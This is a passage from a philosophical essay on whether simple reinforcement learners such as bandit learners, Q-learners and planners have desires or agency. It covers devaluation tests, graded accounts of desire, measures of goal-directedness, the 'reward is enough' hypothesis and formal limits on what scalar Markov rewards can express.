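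In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung objects that Butlin describes only goal-directed control, the ability that the devaluation test detects. Parts of the brain that control movement may calculate the results of possible movements without the person being able to notice or reflect on the calculations. If such calculations were enough for acting for reasons, the movements they produce might count too. Dung proposes instead that an agent acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, though he leaves open whether something less would be enough. This seems too demanding as a condition for desire, since a two-year-old can want a biscuit without being able to reflect on reasons for wanting it.

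Dung himself does not limit wanting to planners. He treats goals, preferences and wants as the same thing, and in his minimal sense all living things have them, because describing living things this way helps people predict what they do. He accepts that even habitual control shows preferences between states of the world.

More recently, Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, identifies agency with the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions. Davoody Beni intends the definition to cover both artificial and natural agents, but neither of the two learners satisfies it. Some recent proofs suggest that a system able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its world, but the two-room learner pursues only one goal.

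Drawing the same line for desire would not exclude small programs. Butlin describes a planner called R-Max, which keeps its model in lookup tables and chooses by working through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. For the two rooms, a similar planner could store the next situation and the reward for each of the three actions, using six entries instead of three. Searching ahead would take only a few more lines of code. Someone who rejected the reward-based theory because a table of three numbers could not want food would probably object to this view for the same reason.

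A defender of the planning view should therefore object to what the Q-learner stores, not to the size of the program. The planner keeps separate records of what its actions lead to and how good the results are, and combines them to choose. This gives a better reason to say that the planner wants the food than anything in the Q-learner does, because the Q-learner uses one number for both.

### Habits and intentions without a model

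People's habits can fail the devaluation test as well. Someone who moved house last week may drive halfway to the old one before noticing. If desire requires planning, no desire explains the wrong turn, although most people would say the driver wanted to get home. The planning view can still say that the driver wants to be at home, because the driver knows the town well enough to plan a new route once the mistake is clear. The Q-learner has only habits and cannot plan.

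Animals that cannot plan would be a harder case for this view. Shevlin (2017), in *The Lower Bounds of Desire*, argues that even animals that lack beliefs and other attitudes with that kind of content might have basic desires, mediated by sensations such as hunger and thirst. This conflicts with Butlin's view that hunger is not a desire. If Shevlin is right, desire does not require planning, but his argument supports attributing desires to the Q-learner only if it has sensations.

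In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) defend the Q-learner's side more directly, arguing that model-free learners can have intentions, partly because the law defines some wrongs, such as deception, by intent. They start from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, on which a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The definition does not mention planning. They suggest that a learner rewarded for a result could be said to desire that result, and training makes the learner more likely to do what has brought it about.

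They admit that this may be stretching the word "belief", since a learner without a model cannot predict what its action will do. They therefore turn to another of Duff's tests, on which people intend an effect if they would consider the action a failure without it. For a learner with stored values, failure could show up as something like disappointment. For example, when the Q-learner has a value of 0.75 for eating and the meal brings 0, the prediction error is −0.75.

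This test is too easy to pass. A bandit learner that expects 0.9 from a lever and gets nothing has an error of −0.9, so it would have intentions too. The test also identifies the wrong object of intention. The error depends on the number the learner receives, not on what the number was for, so at most the learner would count as intending to get reward rather than food.

Ashton and Franklin also rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who argues that habitual actions can be intentional. But Schlosser's argument, as they report it, requires that the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. A commuter who no longer thinks about the route once decided to go to work, but no Q-learner has ever made such a decision, so the comparison with human habits supports the case for Q-learners less than it first appears to. Ashton and Franklin conclude that we may be able to call model-free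 learners intentional only when we consider them together with the environment that trained them. This is close to the result of the one-situation test, where the same Q-learning code counted as an agent or not depending on the world it had learned in.

### The influence of the word "agent"

Programmers call any reinforcement learner an agent, including a bandit learner, and this may make the case for agency look stronger than it is. The blog post *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"* compares the practice to a detective calling a suspect "criminal" before looking at the evidence. It recommends "policy", the technical term for a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The trained Q-learner's policy is to go on in A and eat in B, which sounds much less like the behavior of something with desires. The post also objects to "reward", because the word suggests pleasure and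 implies that the program will seek reward out. One reader replied that it is easier to keep the word "agent" and explain that such a program is often just a bundle of reactions to situations.

Butlin gives a reason for treating Q-learners and bandit learners differently although programmers call both agents, so his argument does not depend on the word "agent". But his case against Dretske starts from the observation that people do not naturally describe AlexNet as an agent, and the way engineers talk may have influenced what sounds natural to them. A follower of Dretske could accept that AlexNet acts when it labels a picture. It would be much harder to accept that AlexNet wants to label pandas correctly, so if Dretske's conditions are enough for action, desire must require something more.

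## The view that desire comes in degrees of representational richness

On this view, desire comes in degrees. A bandit learner has very little of it, a Q-learner slightly more, and a planner more still, because each represents more about the results of its actions. Raising a Q-learner's discount factor from 0 to 0.01 seems too small a change to give a desire to something that had none. Someone who agrees, but doubts that a table of three numbers wants food as a person does, can adopt this view instead of looking for a line between systems that have desires and systems that don't.

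Desires also differ in strength, which is separate from representational richness. A woman who would quite like some tea has a weak desire, but it is fully a desire because she can picture the tea, plan how to get it and give up the plan if the phone rings. Multiplying a Q-learner's reward by 1,000 may strengthen any desire it has, but the learner represents no more than before. In *The Natural History of Desire* (2015), the philosopher David Spurrett puts strength at the core of the ordinary idea of desire, since an agent that can do only one of two things does the one it wants more. Gradualists, as I will call people who hold the view discussed here, ask how fully a state counts as a desire.

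### From one number per lever to goals that can change

The first two steps are the bandit learner's one value per option and the Q-learner's separate values for each situation.

Values can also attach to features that situations share. Suppose room B smells of food, and after two runs the learner enters a new room, C, that smells the same. The table's entry for eating in C is 0, because every new entry starts at 0. A learner that had attached the value to the smell would start at 0.75. That estimate might be wrong, but it would be based on past experience, even though the learner had never been in C.

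A model of consequences lets an agent use new information about an outcome immediately, which is how the planner avoided the bad food while the Q-learner walked to it.

A learner that weighs several goals by adding up values learned separately for each can choose badly. Suppose it faces two doors. One leads to a counter where it can take a full meal or a full drink, each worth 1, but not both. The other leads to a café that serves both a smaller meal and a smaller drink, worth 0.6 each. Leaving discounting aside, a table trained only on food assigns 1 to the counter and 0.6 to the café, and so does a table trained only on water. Adding the tables gives 2 for the counter and 1.2 for the café, so the learner picks the counter and gets only 1, when the café would have given it 1.2. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make the same point with a rat that could collect a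 large cheese and two small ones. If the rat averages its best route past one small cheese with its best route past the other, it may walk straight to the large cheese and miss both small ones.

A learner with a single table, trained on food and water together, would learn to prefer the café. If thirst then doubled the value of water, the counter would be better, by 2 to 1.8, but the learner would have to discover this from new trips. A planner that separately recorded what each place offers and how much each thing is currently worth could switch at once.

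Even that planner would have fixed goals. A person can come to care about something new, as Sripada's child does about the Detroit Lions, or decide that an old ambition was a mistake.

These steps need not come in this order. A planner with lookup tables has a model but cannot generalize to a new room, while a Q-learner that uses features can generalize without a model. This makes "ladder" a slightly misleading word, which matters when someone asks which of two learners is higher up.

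### Ladders in the evolution of minds

Philosophers who study how minds evolved have proposed scales of their own. Kim Sterelny's scale, from a 2003 book that Spurrett examines, starts with detection systems, which link one cue to one response. For example, a cockroach runs when hairs on its head register a gust of air. Animals improve on this by combining several cues and by having several possible responses to what they detect. Sterelny thinks animals with both improvements have something like beliefs.

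Sterelny does not think desire developed in the same way. In his view, most animals can manage with drives, such as thirst, which signal that the body is out of balance. A built-in ranking determines which drive takes priority. Predators and rivals send misleading signals, but the parts of one body do not benefit from deceiving each other, so an animal can track its own needs in simpler ways. Sterelny reserves "preferences" for motivation that represents goals in the outside world and supports reasoning about how to reach them. He thinks humans and perhaps a few other species have preferences, but that even humans are only partly motivated by them.

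Spurrett replies that signals inside the body are less clear than this. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors for sugar, and the nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, while the cheeks have about four. Even a perfect signal often wouldn't settle what the animal should do. A cold animal can shiver, huddle or move somewhere warmer, and each option has its own drawbacks and risks. Such an animal needs a way to rank its actions by what they return.

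This account requires much less for desire than Sterelny's does. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett also calls these rankings preferences, and treats them as minimal desires. They are worth the resources they use when an animal has many possible actions with varied demands and benefits. He imagines a creature with a separate appendage for each activity, such as drinking or scratching. But a dog walks and scratches with the same leg, so something has to settle which use comes first. Spurrett cites the success of model-free reinforcement learning as evidence that preferences can work without beliefs.

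A Q-learner therefore has a minimal desire on Spurrett's account. A bandit learner probably doesn't quite have one, because Spurrett defines preferences as rankings that depend on the detected state of the world or the animal. He also warns that many model-free programs are given help that no animal gets. A chess program, for instance, receives the position of every piece and never has to tell a bishop from a pawn. The two-room learner is given the same kind of help whenever its program supplies the name of the room. Preferences also make almost no difference in its world, since a fixed rule of always going on would get just as much reward.

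Papineau's *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition; Why Animals Cannot Think* (2001) is about a much higher step. He argues that animals use only means that they or their ancestors have already used to reach some end, while humans can learn a new means by watching. The published version, *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001), opens with a man who needs a haircut. He works out that he should put on his shoes and walk to Camden Town, because the barber down the road would want to discuss philosophy.

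Programs don't fit this distinction neatly. A Q-learner can learn from a record of another program's trips, but only if the record includes the other program's rewards. But a child can learn to open a biscuit tin by watching someone else do it, without getting a biscuit or being told how good the biscuit was.

### Scoring the learners on Dung's five dimensions

Dung's account of agency uses five separate scales instead of the ladder. He does not score programs as small as these, but his definitions suggest the following scores, assuming all three programs run in simulation and the planner has learned its own model.

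| Dimension | What raises the score | Bandit learner | Q-learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Pursuing a state despite disturbances; choosing by separate records of outcomes and their value | Low | Low | High |
| Autonomy | Acting unprompted; relying on learning more than on design | Some | Some | Some |
| Efficacy | Changing the world without human help | Low | Low | Low |
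| Planning | Learned sensitivity to what an action makes possible later | None | Low | Low |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on them as reasons | None | None | None |

The Q-learner gets a score for planning, even though it never looks ahead, because Dung follows Butlin in requiring only a learned sensitivity to instrumental value.

On Dung's account, one system has more agency overall than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. By that rule, the planner has the most agency and the bandit learner the least. But if the bandit learner controlled a robot arm that sorts parcels, it would score higher than the simulated Q-learner on efficacy and lower on planning, so neither would have more agency overall.

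Efficacy should not count towards desire. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have reduced agency. But they do not want things any less, or in any lesser sense, than they did before.

### Desires made out of smaller desires

The abstract of a talk called *Desire homuncularism* proposes a different kind of richness. It develops a late suggestion of Dennett's that a genuine mind needs parts that themselves care about things in simpler ways. On this view, complex desires resemble the goals of a volunteer club, which shift when the club gains or loses members because those goals come from what the members want. A corporation, by contrast, goes on pursuing profit when it replaces an employee.

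The speaker also argues that goals built this way are harder to fake. Someone could satisfy a profit motive by altering numbers in a spreadsheet, but faking the club's goal would require fooling every member separately. The goal of a Q-learner that receives a bare number is even easier to fake than the corporation's, because sending it a 1 supplies everything its learning responds to.

If this is right, most of the ladder measures the wrong thing. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo has a complex model of the game, but *Desire homuncularism* compares its goal to a thermostat's. A planner would likewise know more than a Q-learner without caring more. Wiring ten bandit learners together wouldn't produce caring either, unless each already cared about something. The talk traces the simplest caring to processes that keep each other going, as in living things, though it allows that a machine could have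 such processes.

The contrast between clubs and corporations is helpful, but desire probably doesn't need many parts that care. A man who has given up everything else to find his missing daughter has one overriding goal, and his desire does not seem thin. The speaker could answer that his body and brain still contain many smaller strivings. That seems true, but then the example no longer shows that having several sources makes a desire fuller.

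### Putting a number on goal-directedness

A gradualist might hope to measure the degree directly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a formula that measures how much better someone could predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse that can go towards some cheese or away from it, and goes towards it 80 percent of the time. They consider a range of predictions, each of which assumes that the mouse pursues cheese with a certain degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The best of these gives an 80 percent chance of going towards the cheese. They take the average logarithm of the probability it assigned to what the mouse did, and subtract the logarithm for a random guess:

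(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. One that moved at random would score 0.

The same calculation works for the small learners. Suppose a bandit learner has one lever that always gives a reward of 1 and another that never gives any. If it explores on one turn in ten, it ends up pulling the good lever 95 percent of the time and scores 0.49 per pull. Without exploration it scores 0.69. The trained Q-learner, which always goes on from room A, also scores 0.69. So does the planner, and so would a program whose only instruction was "go on". The score depends only on what a system does, not on how it comes to do it, so it cannot be used to rank systems by representational richness.

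Multiplying the reward by 1,000 leaves the score unchanged, so the measure does keep strength separate from richness. But the score grows with the number of choices. Once Tomasik's program can walk home in nine steps with two options at each, it would score 6.24, nine times the score of the two-room learner that uses the same rule. This fits MacDermott and colleagues' description of the score as the amount of evidence for a goal. In one of their experiments, the best policy scored lower when they enlarged the target area, because success on an easier task is weaker evidence of trying.

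The formula also fails to distinguish the Q-learner from the planner in the devaluation test. When the food has gone bad, the Q-learner still walks to it, which is the worst choice available, while the planner stays away. Both score 0.69 because the formula counts perfect failure as equal to perfect success. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give behavior like the Q-learner's a negative score instead. The Q-learner would then score −0.69 and the planner would still score 0.69.

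Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether a policy is nearly optimal for many simple reward functions. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead separate trying from ability. They divide a system's improvement over random choice by the improvement it could have made with full use of its abilities. When they tested language models on building towers from blocks, most of the models fell short of what they could do, often because they measured the blocks too few times.

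By that standard, the exploring bandit learner scores 0.9, because it averages 0.95, while random choice averages 0.5 and perfect choice averages 1. But if its exploration rule counts as one of its limits, 0.95 is the best average it can reach, so it scores 1. A simple program can't perform below its limits, so a score of 1 shows very little about it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be after this piece, any cheese or relief from hunger, and its behavior in the maze may fit all three. Similarly, the Q-learner's score is 0.69 whether the proposed goal is eating, being in room B or getting a reward of 1.

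Looking inside a system may help show how rich its representations are. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model find its way across a grid and trained other programs to read its internal activity. They recovered a rough map that included the model's position and the goal, along with plans several moves long. The model also picked up a useless key in 17 percent of its trips through one kind of maze. A gradualist would want to count maps and plans toward desire, and can check whether a Q-learner has them by reading its table.

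### Whether the scale has a zero

A thermostat that turns the heating on whenever the room is cold, and off whenever it is warm, gets the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. It also seems to pass Dung's test for minimal goal-directedness, since it keeps the room in a certain state despite disturbances. On both scales, zero is for things such as tables and systems that act at random. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a stricter scale, Chiappetta and Mahari's test of purpose, on which level 0 is for systems with no representation of a goal and purely reactive behavior. A thermostat would probably be at that level, but so would a trained Q-learner.

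A gradualist could say that a system must learn from reward to have desires to any degree. This excludes thermostats, but it reintroduces the sharp line that the reward-based theory draws between systems with desires and systems without them. The gradualist would then disagree with Schroeder only about whether some desires are more fully desires than others.

The other option is to say that thermostats have a small degree of desire, as do toilet cisterns, which stop filling when the float rises. This is more plausible than it sounds. Someone who has learned three words of Finnish knows more Finnish than someone who has learned none, but doesn't speak it. Similarly, a thermostat could have slightly more of what desire consists of than a stone has, without wanting anything. This reply works as long as nothing important depends on such a small degree of desire, and it fails for anyone who also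 gives moral weight in proportion to degree.

### Richer desires and fuller desires

Richness might make a desire more elaborate without making it more of a desire, which is the more serious difficulty for this view. Some goals are indeed unavailable to simple learners. Abel and Ho describe a proof that the usual kind of reward rule, which depends only on the present situation, cannot express every way of dividing policies into good and bad.

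For example, suppose the goal is to eat the same dish at lunch and dinner, either soup or salad. Soup at dinner must then bring more reward than salad if lunch was soup, and less if lunch was salad. This is impossible if the reward for dinner depends only on what the learner eats at dinner. A learner that remembered lunch could have this goal. But a person who wants the same dish twice doesn't thereby have more of a desire than a person who just wants soup.

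Spurrett gives a reason to think the same is true of planning. He calls means-end reasoning "primarily a representational achievement", because it consists in simulating what would follow from an action and then judging the result with the sensitivity to reward that the agent already had. On that account, a planner represents more than a Q-learner does but has the same kind of motivation.

Gradualists can reply that the later steps change what a state does as well as what it is about. Abel and Ho hold that goals combine with other goals and with new knowledge. A runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch. The planner can likewise use its record of how good the food is to make new choices, while the Q-learner's entry for going on can only make going on more or less likely. If part of being a desire is working together with beliefs and other desires,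 then the planner's record has more of what makes a state a desire than the Q-learner's entry does, even when both learners are after the same food.

This seems the best defense of the view, but it undermines the claim that the degrees are degrees of representation. A hungry newborn plans less well than a small planning program and weighs fewer goals than a good chess program, yet its hunger is a far better candidate for desire than anything in either. If its hunger is a fuller desire because it brings distress, relief and attention as well as action, then the scale has to include those effects, and a program with the richest representations could still rank low on it.

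The gradualist would then have more dimensions to combine. A single score would require weighting each dimension, and nobody has proposed a principled way to do that. But many ordinary comparisons don't need one. A runner with asthma is clearly healthier than a man in intensive care, though there may be no answer to whether she is healthier than a friend with a bad knee. Similarly, a gradualist can say that a person's desire for tea is more fully a desire than anything in a bandit learner, without having to rank the newborn against the planner.

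## Whether maximizing reward is enough for general agency

On the gradualist's scale, a Q-learner ranks near the bottom and a person near the top, but the same process, maximizing reward, might produce both. Some leading researchers in reinforcement learning think that maximizing reward is enough to produce most of the abilities that make up intelligence. If they are right, a Q-learner may differ only in scale from a general agent, one that can pursue many goals in many kinds of situations. That would make it harder to claim that the general agent wants things while the Q-learner wants nothing.

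### What "reward is enough" could mean

Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) quotes him as saying that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number that an agent receives, which is what "reward" means throughout this debate. The hypothesis is about goals and doesn't address whether a learner that pursues one will become intelligent.

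Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) make a stronger claim in *Reward is enough*, hypothesizing that intelligence and its abilities all serve the maximization of reward. To minimize its hunger, a squirrel has to recognize good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff so that other squirrels don't steal them. Even a trivial reward might be enough. An agent that got +1 for every round pebble it collected would collect more by understanding tides, persuading people to help and eventually founding a pebble-collecting corporation.

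The slogan "reward is enough" could mean only that, for each ability, some reward function would favor it. This is close to trivial. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that any fixed rule assigning one action to each situation can be favored by giving a reward of +1 whenever the agent follows the rule and −1 otherwise. This leaves the learner little to discover, because the designer must already be able to specify the right action in every situation. Silver and colleagues accept that designers can construct such rewards, but say that they mean something much stronger.

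On a more ambitious reading, anything that did maximize a simple reward in a rich enough world would have the abilities, even if nobody had rewarded them separately. This is plausible but close to true by definition, since saying that a world requires memory means that nothing without memory gets the most reward there. Which abilities a given world requires is still a real question, so the TechTalks essay *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) seems too harsh in calling the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless. For example, real squirrels feed themselves without language, but they are not maximizers, and a squirrel that truly maximized its food might do better with language.

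In practice, the most important reading is that a real learning procedure would acquire the abilities by trial and error. Silver and colleagues conjecture this but give no guarantee about how much experience it would take. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ended. It discovered new opening sequences, and the same method worked for chess and shogi. But a board game has a few fixed rules and a clear result, so success there is weak evidence about the world outside games.

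An agent that maximizes reward can do far better than one that has to learn from it. Suppose a lock has 20 two-way switches, and the reward is 1 if all 20 are right and 0 otherwise. A maximizer opens the lock every time. A Q-learner that starts with an empty table and tries settings at random needs about a million attempts, on average, before it gets any reward to learn from. The designer could help by giving a small reward for each correct switch. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, distinguish between using reward to define the task and using it to leave "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task. But the designer usually has to know something about the solution to choose rewards that help.

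Haas (2023) takes a more cautious position in *The Evaluative Mind*, accepting that the mind constantly assesses things as better or worse, as well as representing what they are like, but not that all thinking depends on these assessments. Evolved minds are messy and probably have some capacities that don't involve value. And if a theorist can redescribe any behavior as reward maximization, it is hard to test whether the description is right. Haas treats the claim of Silver and colleagues partly as a practical bet, which people can test by trying to build general intelligence by maximizing reward.

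Haas also distinguishes the claim that reward maximization causes intelligent abilities from the claim that intelligent processes are reward maximization. The difference matters for desire. Exercise makes people strong, but they are still strong when they aren't exercising. Similarly, reward could produce a general agent whose abilities no longer had much in common with a Q-learner's.

### Why the table cannot simply grow

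A Q-learner cannot become a general agent just by getting a bigger table. Suppose a learner describes its situation with 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether the door is open and whether it is raining, and chooses among four actions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, so the table needs about 5 × 10³⁰ entries. A machine that filled in a billion entries a second would take about 160 trillion years, more than 10,000 times the age of the universe. And a hundred features is very few, since even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 dots has that many.

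The proof that Q-learning converges doesn't help, because it assumes that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. With a table this size, the learner would almost never meet the same situation twice, and experience in one situation would not change the entries for any other.

Engineers therefore replace the table with a formula that calculates values from features. The simplest formula has one adjustable weight for each feature and action, or 400 weights here. It adds up the weights of the features that are present, so it can't represent the value of an action that is good when exactly one of two features is present and useless when neither or both are. A neural network can represent such combinations, and its weights can be learned from the prediction error, much as the table's values are.

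A larger system may use the same learning rule as a tabular Q-learner, but it no longer stores its values in a table. Someone who accepts the reward-based theory can say that the learning signal, which is the part that matters for desire, is the same in both systems. A gradualist will answer that the larger system can apply what it learned in one situation to another, so the two systems differ in what they represent as well as in scale.

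### A goal that no ordinary reward expresses

An ordinary reward ignores everything that happened earlier, so it cannot express the goal of eating the same dish at lunch and dinner. Abel and colleagues proved this with a world of two situations and two actions, where the goal is to take a different action in each situation.

Suppose a learner is in one of two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and pressing either button takes it to the other room. In the left room, pressing red gives a reward of a and pressing blue gives b. In the right room, red gives c and blue gives d.

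| Button in left room | Button in right room | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | a + d |
| Blue | Red | Yes | b + c |
| Red | Red | No | a + c |
| Blue | Blue | No | b + d |

The two acceptable policies have a combined reward of a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones, so the designer cannot choose numbers that make both acceptable policies get more reward than both unacceptable ones. A discount factor makes no difference, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor in every row.

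*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a more general result. Under an ordinary reward function, each situation has a set of best actions, and every policy that combines those actions is optimal. So no such function can make the policies that always go in the same direction on a grid the only optimal ones. In the two rooms, one or more of the four policies can be counted as acceptable in 15 ways, and only nine of these match the optimal policies of some reward function.

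Abel and colleagues tested random goals of this kind in small worlds, mostly with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setup, some of the goals had no matching reward function, and a smaller share had one when the acceptable policies were less alike. They also found efficient methods for constructing the reward function when one exists.

A reward can produce the right behavior without giving the learner the right goal. Suppose a designer wants a learner to choose different colors in two rooms, and gives a reward of 1 for pressing red in the left room and 1 for pressing blue in the right. The learner will then choose different colors. But if the red button in the left room breaks, the learner has to press blue there, and it will keep pressing blue in the right room because the reward for that is still 1. Someone who wanted the two choices to differ would switch to red in the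 right room.

Memory solves the problem, as it does with the two meals, but the learner's situation must then include the last button it pressed, which doubles the table from four entries to eight. Each further press the learner must remember doubles the table again.

### When a single number can express a goal

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals satisfy the reward hypothesis. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories (sequences of observations and actions) and among gambles over histories. An ordinary reward function can express such a goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

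Four of these come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Given any two gambles, the agent must prefer one or be indifferent. It must not prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mixing the same third possibility into two gambles must not reverse the agent's preference between them. For any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one.

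These four conditions are enough for a reward that depends on the entire past, but computing that reward could require remembering all of it. Bowling and colleagues add a condition that removes the need for memory: putting the same first step before two histories may weaken the preference between them but never reverse it. The two-button goal breaks this condition, because pressing blue is better after red and pressing red is better after blue.

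Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that every goal meets even the first condition. Someone may be unable to rank justice against happiness, or a walk on the beach against breakfast, without being indifferent between them. This can't happen to a learner with a single reward, because any two reward totals are either equal or one is higher.

Goals with a limit attached are another problem, because they break the condition about mixed gambles. Bowling and colleagues show this with an example similar to the following. Suppose a delivery company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average energy use to 10 units a day. Route A earns 5 and uses 10 units, while route B earns 8 but uses 12, which is over the limit, so the company prefers A. If half of all days have no deliveries, and the company earns nothing and uses 6 units on those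 days, then route A averages earnings of 2.5 and 8 units of energy, and route B averages 4 and 9. Both routes are now within the limit, so the company prefers B, even though the quiet days are the same whichever route it chooses.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argue, against Silver and colleagues, in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a single number is not enough. A second number helps in the two-button example. Suppose one reward counts red presses, another counts blue presses, and both totals must be above zero. Only the two acceptable policies meet this requirement. No weighted sum of the two rewards singles out those two policies, because equal weights make all four policies tie, and unequal weights favor pressing the same color in both rooms. Miura (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that several rewards together can characterize every set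 of fixed policies, apart from degenerate cases.

Silver and colleagues argued that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues add that goals needing several numbers always break at least one of the five conditions, so someone defending Silver and colleagues' view could call such goals irrational. That reply is hard to accept if these goals include ordinary desires. For example, a woman who wants to earn as much as she can without working more than 40 hours a week on average doesn't seem irrational.

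These limits weaken Sutton's hypothesis more than they weaken the claim of Silver and colleagues, who distinguish the two. Even if some goals can't be expressed as a single number, pursuing one that can be could still produce general intelligence. The limits threaten the reward-based theory of desire even less. On that theory, a person who can represent the fact that two rooms differ can treat that fact as a reward, because the representation captures what a reward without memory could not.

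*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* recommends keeping reward as one of several ways to express goals, alongside constraints, logical formulas and open-ended goals. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that evolution is open-ended in this way, and so differs from pursuing a fixed objective. Silver and colleagues, by contrast, treat reproductive success as one possible reward signal that drove the emergence of natural intelligence.

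### What a general agent must have learned

A general agent may also need a model of its world, which the two-room learner lacks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that receive a goal as an instruction, such as to reach one room and then another. For every goal of up to some number of steps, these agents must succeed at least a certain fraction as often as the best possible agent. The paper proves that what such an agent would do for different goals is enough to work out approximately how likely each action is to lead to each situation.

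The method gives the agent either-or goals. In a simplified case, pushing a door opens it with some unknown probability, and the agent's first move commits it to one of two goals, that the door will open at most 60 times in 100 pushes or that it will open more than 60 times. A competent agent picks the likelier one. If a tester raises the threshold from 60 and the agent changes its choice at about 70, the door opens on about 70 percent of pushes.

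The estimate is more accurate when the agent can handle longer goals. If an outcome has a 50 percent chance and the agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often as an optimal agent, the error is at most about 0.105 when the agent can handle goals with 51 steps, and at most 0.033 when it can handle 501. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 situations and five actions. It recovered the probabilities well on average, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

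Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action need not have a model of its environment, because its choices may contain no information about how likely any result is. The bandit learner is close to this case. The Q-learner looks further ahead, since it leaves room A for food that comes later, but the main theorem doesn't apply to it because it has only one goal.

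Giving the Q-learner more goals would change this. Suppose each errand is to visit five rooms in a set order, chosen from ten with repeats allowed, and the learner has a separate table for each of the 100,000 possible errands. With ten rooms, five stages and four actions, each table would need 200 entries, for a total of 20 million. If the learner did well on every errand, its choices would contain information about which actions lead where, even though no entry predicts the next room.

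*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world, and shows that agents with a narrower range of goals already contain enough information for a model. By "world model", Richens and colleagues mean only the probabilities that connect actions to next situations, and they stress that their proof does not show that the agent uses this information to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators.

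The theorem therefore gives only limited support to the view that desire requires planning. The learner with 100,000 tables would contain a model in the theorem's sense and still fail the devaluation test, because it chooses from stored values, as the two-room learner does. The theorem does count against the idea that general agency is just more of what the two-room learner has, because anything with enough goals must have learned facts that the two-room learner's table leaves out.

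### Whether narrow desires can produce broad ones

*Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, a philosophical paper about AlphaZero, argues that a general agent needs "productive" desires, which can direct behavior in many different situations. A hungry rabbit that sees salad comes to want to eat it, and elsewhere its hunger would lead it to want something else. AlphaZero's desire to arrange pieces into a winning position leads only to desires about moves on a digital board. If it wanted to win chess matches in general, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

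The paper's main claim is that a narrow agent cannot become a general one just by getting more intelligent. Experience can correct a belief, as when someone looks out of the window to check for rain, but a new desire has to come from an earlier desire or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. AlphaZero may come to want to move a certain pawn because it wants to win, but getting better at chess will not make it want paper clips.

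The argument depends heavily on how one describes a machine's desire. McCarthy thought his thermostat's goal was that the room should be OK. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that a thermostat desires only to switch on the cooling when its thermometer reaches a certain reading. If it wanted a comfortable room, failing to lower the blinds would be stupid. The Q-learner raises the same problem. Its programmer might say that it wants food, a desire that could guide behavior almost anywhere, but its table supports at most the desires to go on in room A and to eat in room B.

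The claim may also be true by definition. A boy who wants a particular bicycle may come to want money, which can lead him to wash cars and sell his old toys. A narrow desire seems to have produced a broad one. A defender of the claim could reply that the desire for the bicycle was productive all along, because it could direct all this behavior. But if everything a desire leads to counts towards its productivity, no desire can produce a more productive one.

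AlphaZero is limited partly because it can perceive and affect nothing except a board. Silver and colleagues could agree, since they expect general intelligence to arise only in rich environments, and their pebble collector starts with a desire that is productive in the paper's sense. The two papers therefore disagree less than you would expect from their titles. Neither implies that the two-room learner would become a general agent if it stayed in its two rooms.

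### Systems trained by prediction and then by reward

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are based on large language models. Developers train these models first to predict text, much of it written by people, and then with rewards for things such as correct answers and finished tasks. The resulting systems are far more general than AlphaZero, but reward is only part of the reason, so they are an imperfect test of whether maximizing reward is enough for general agency.

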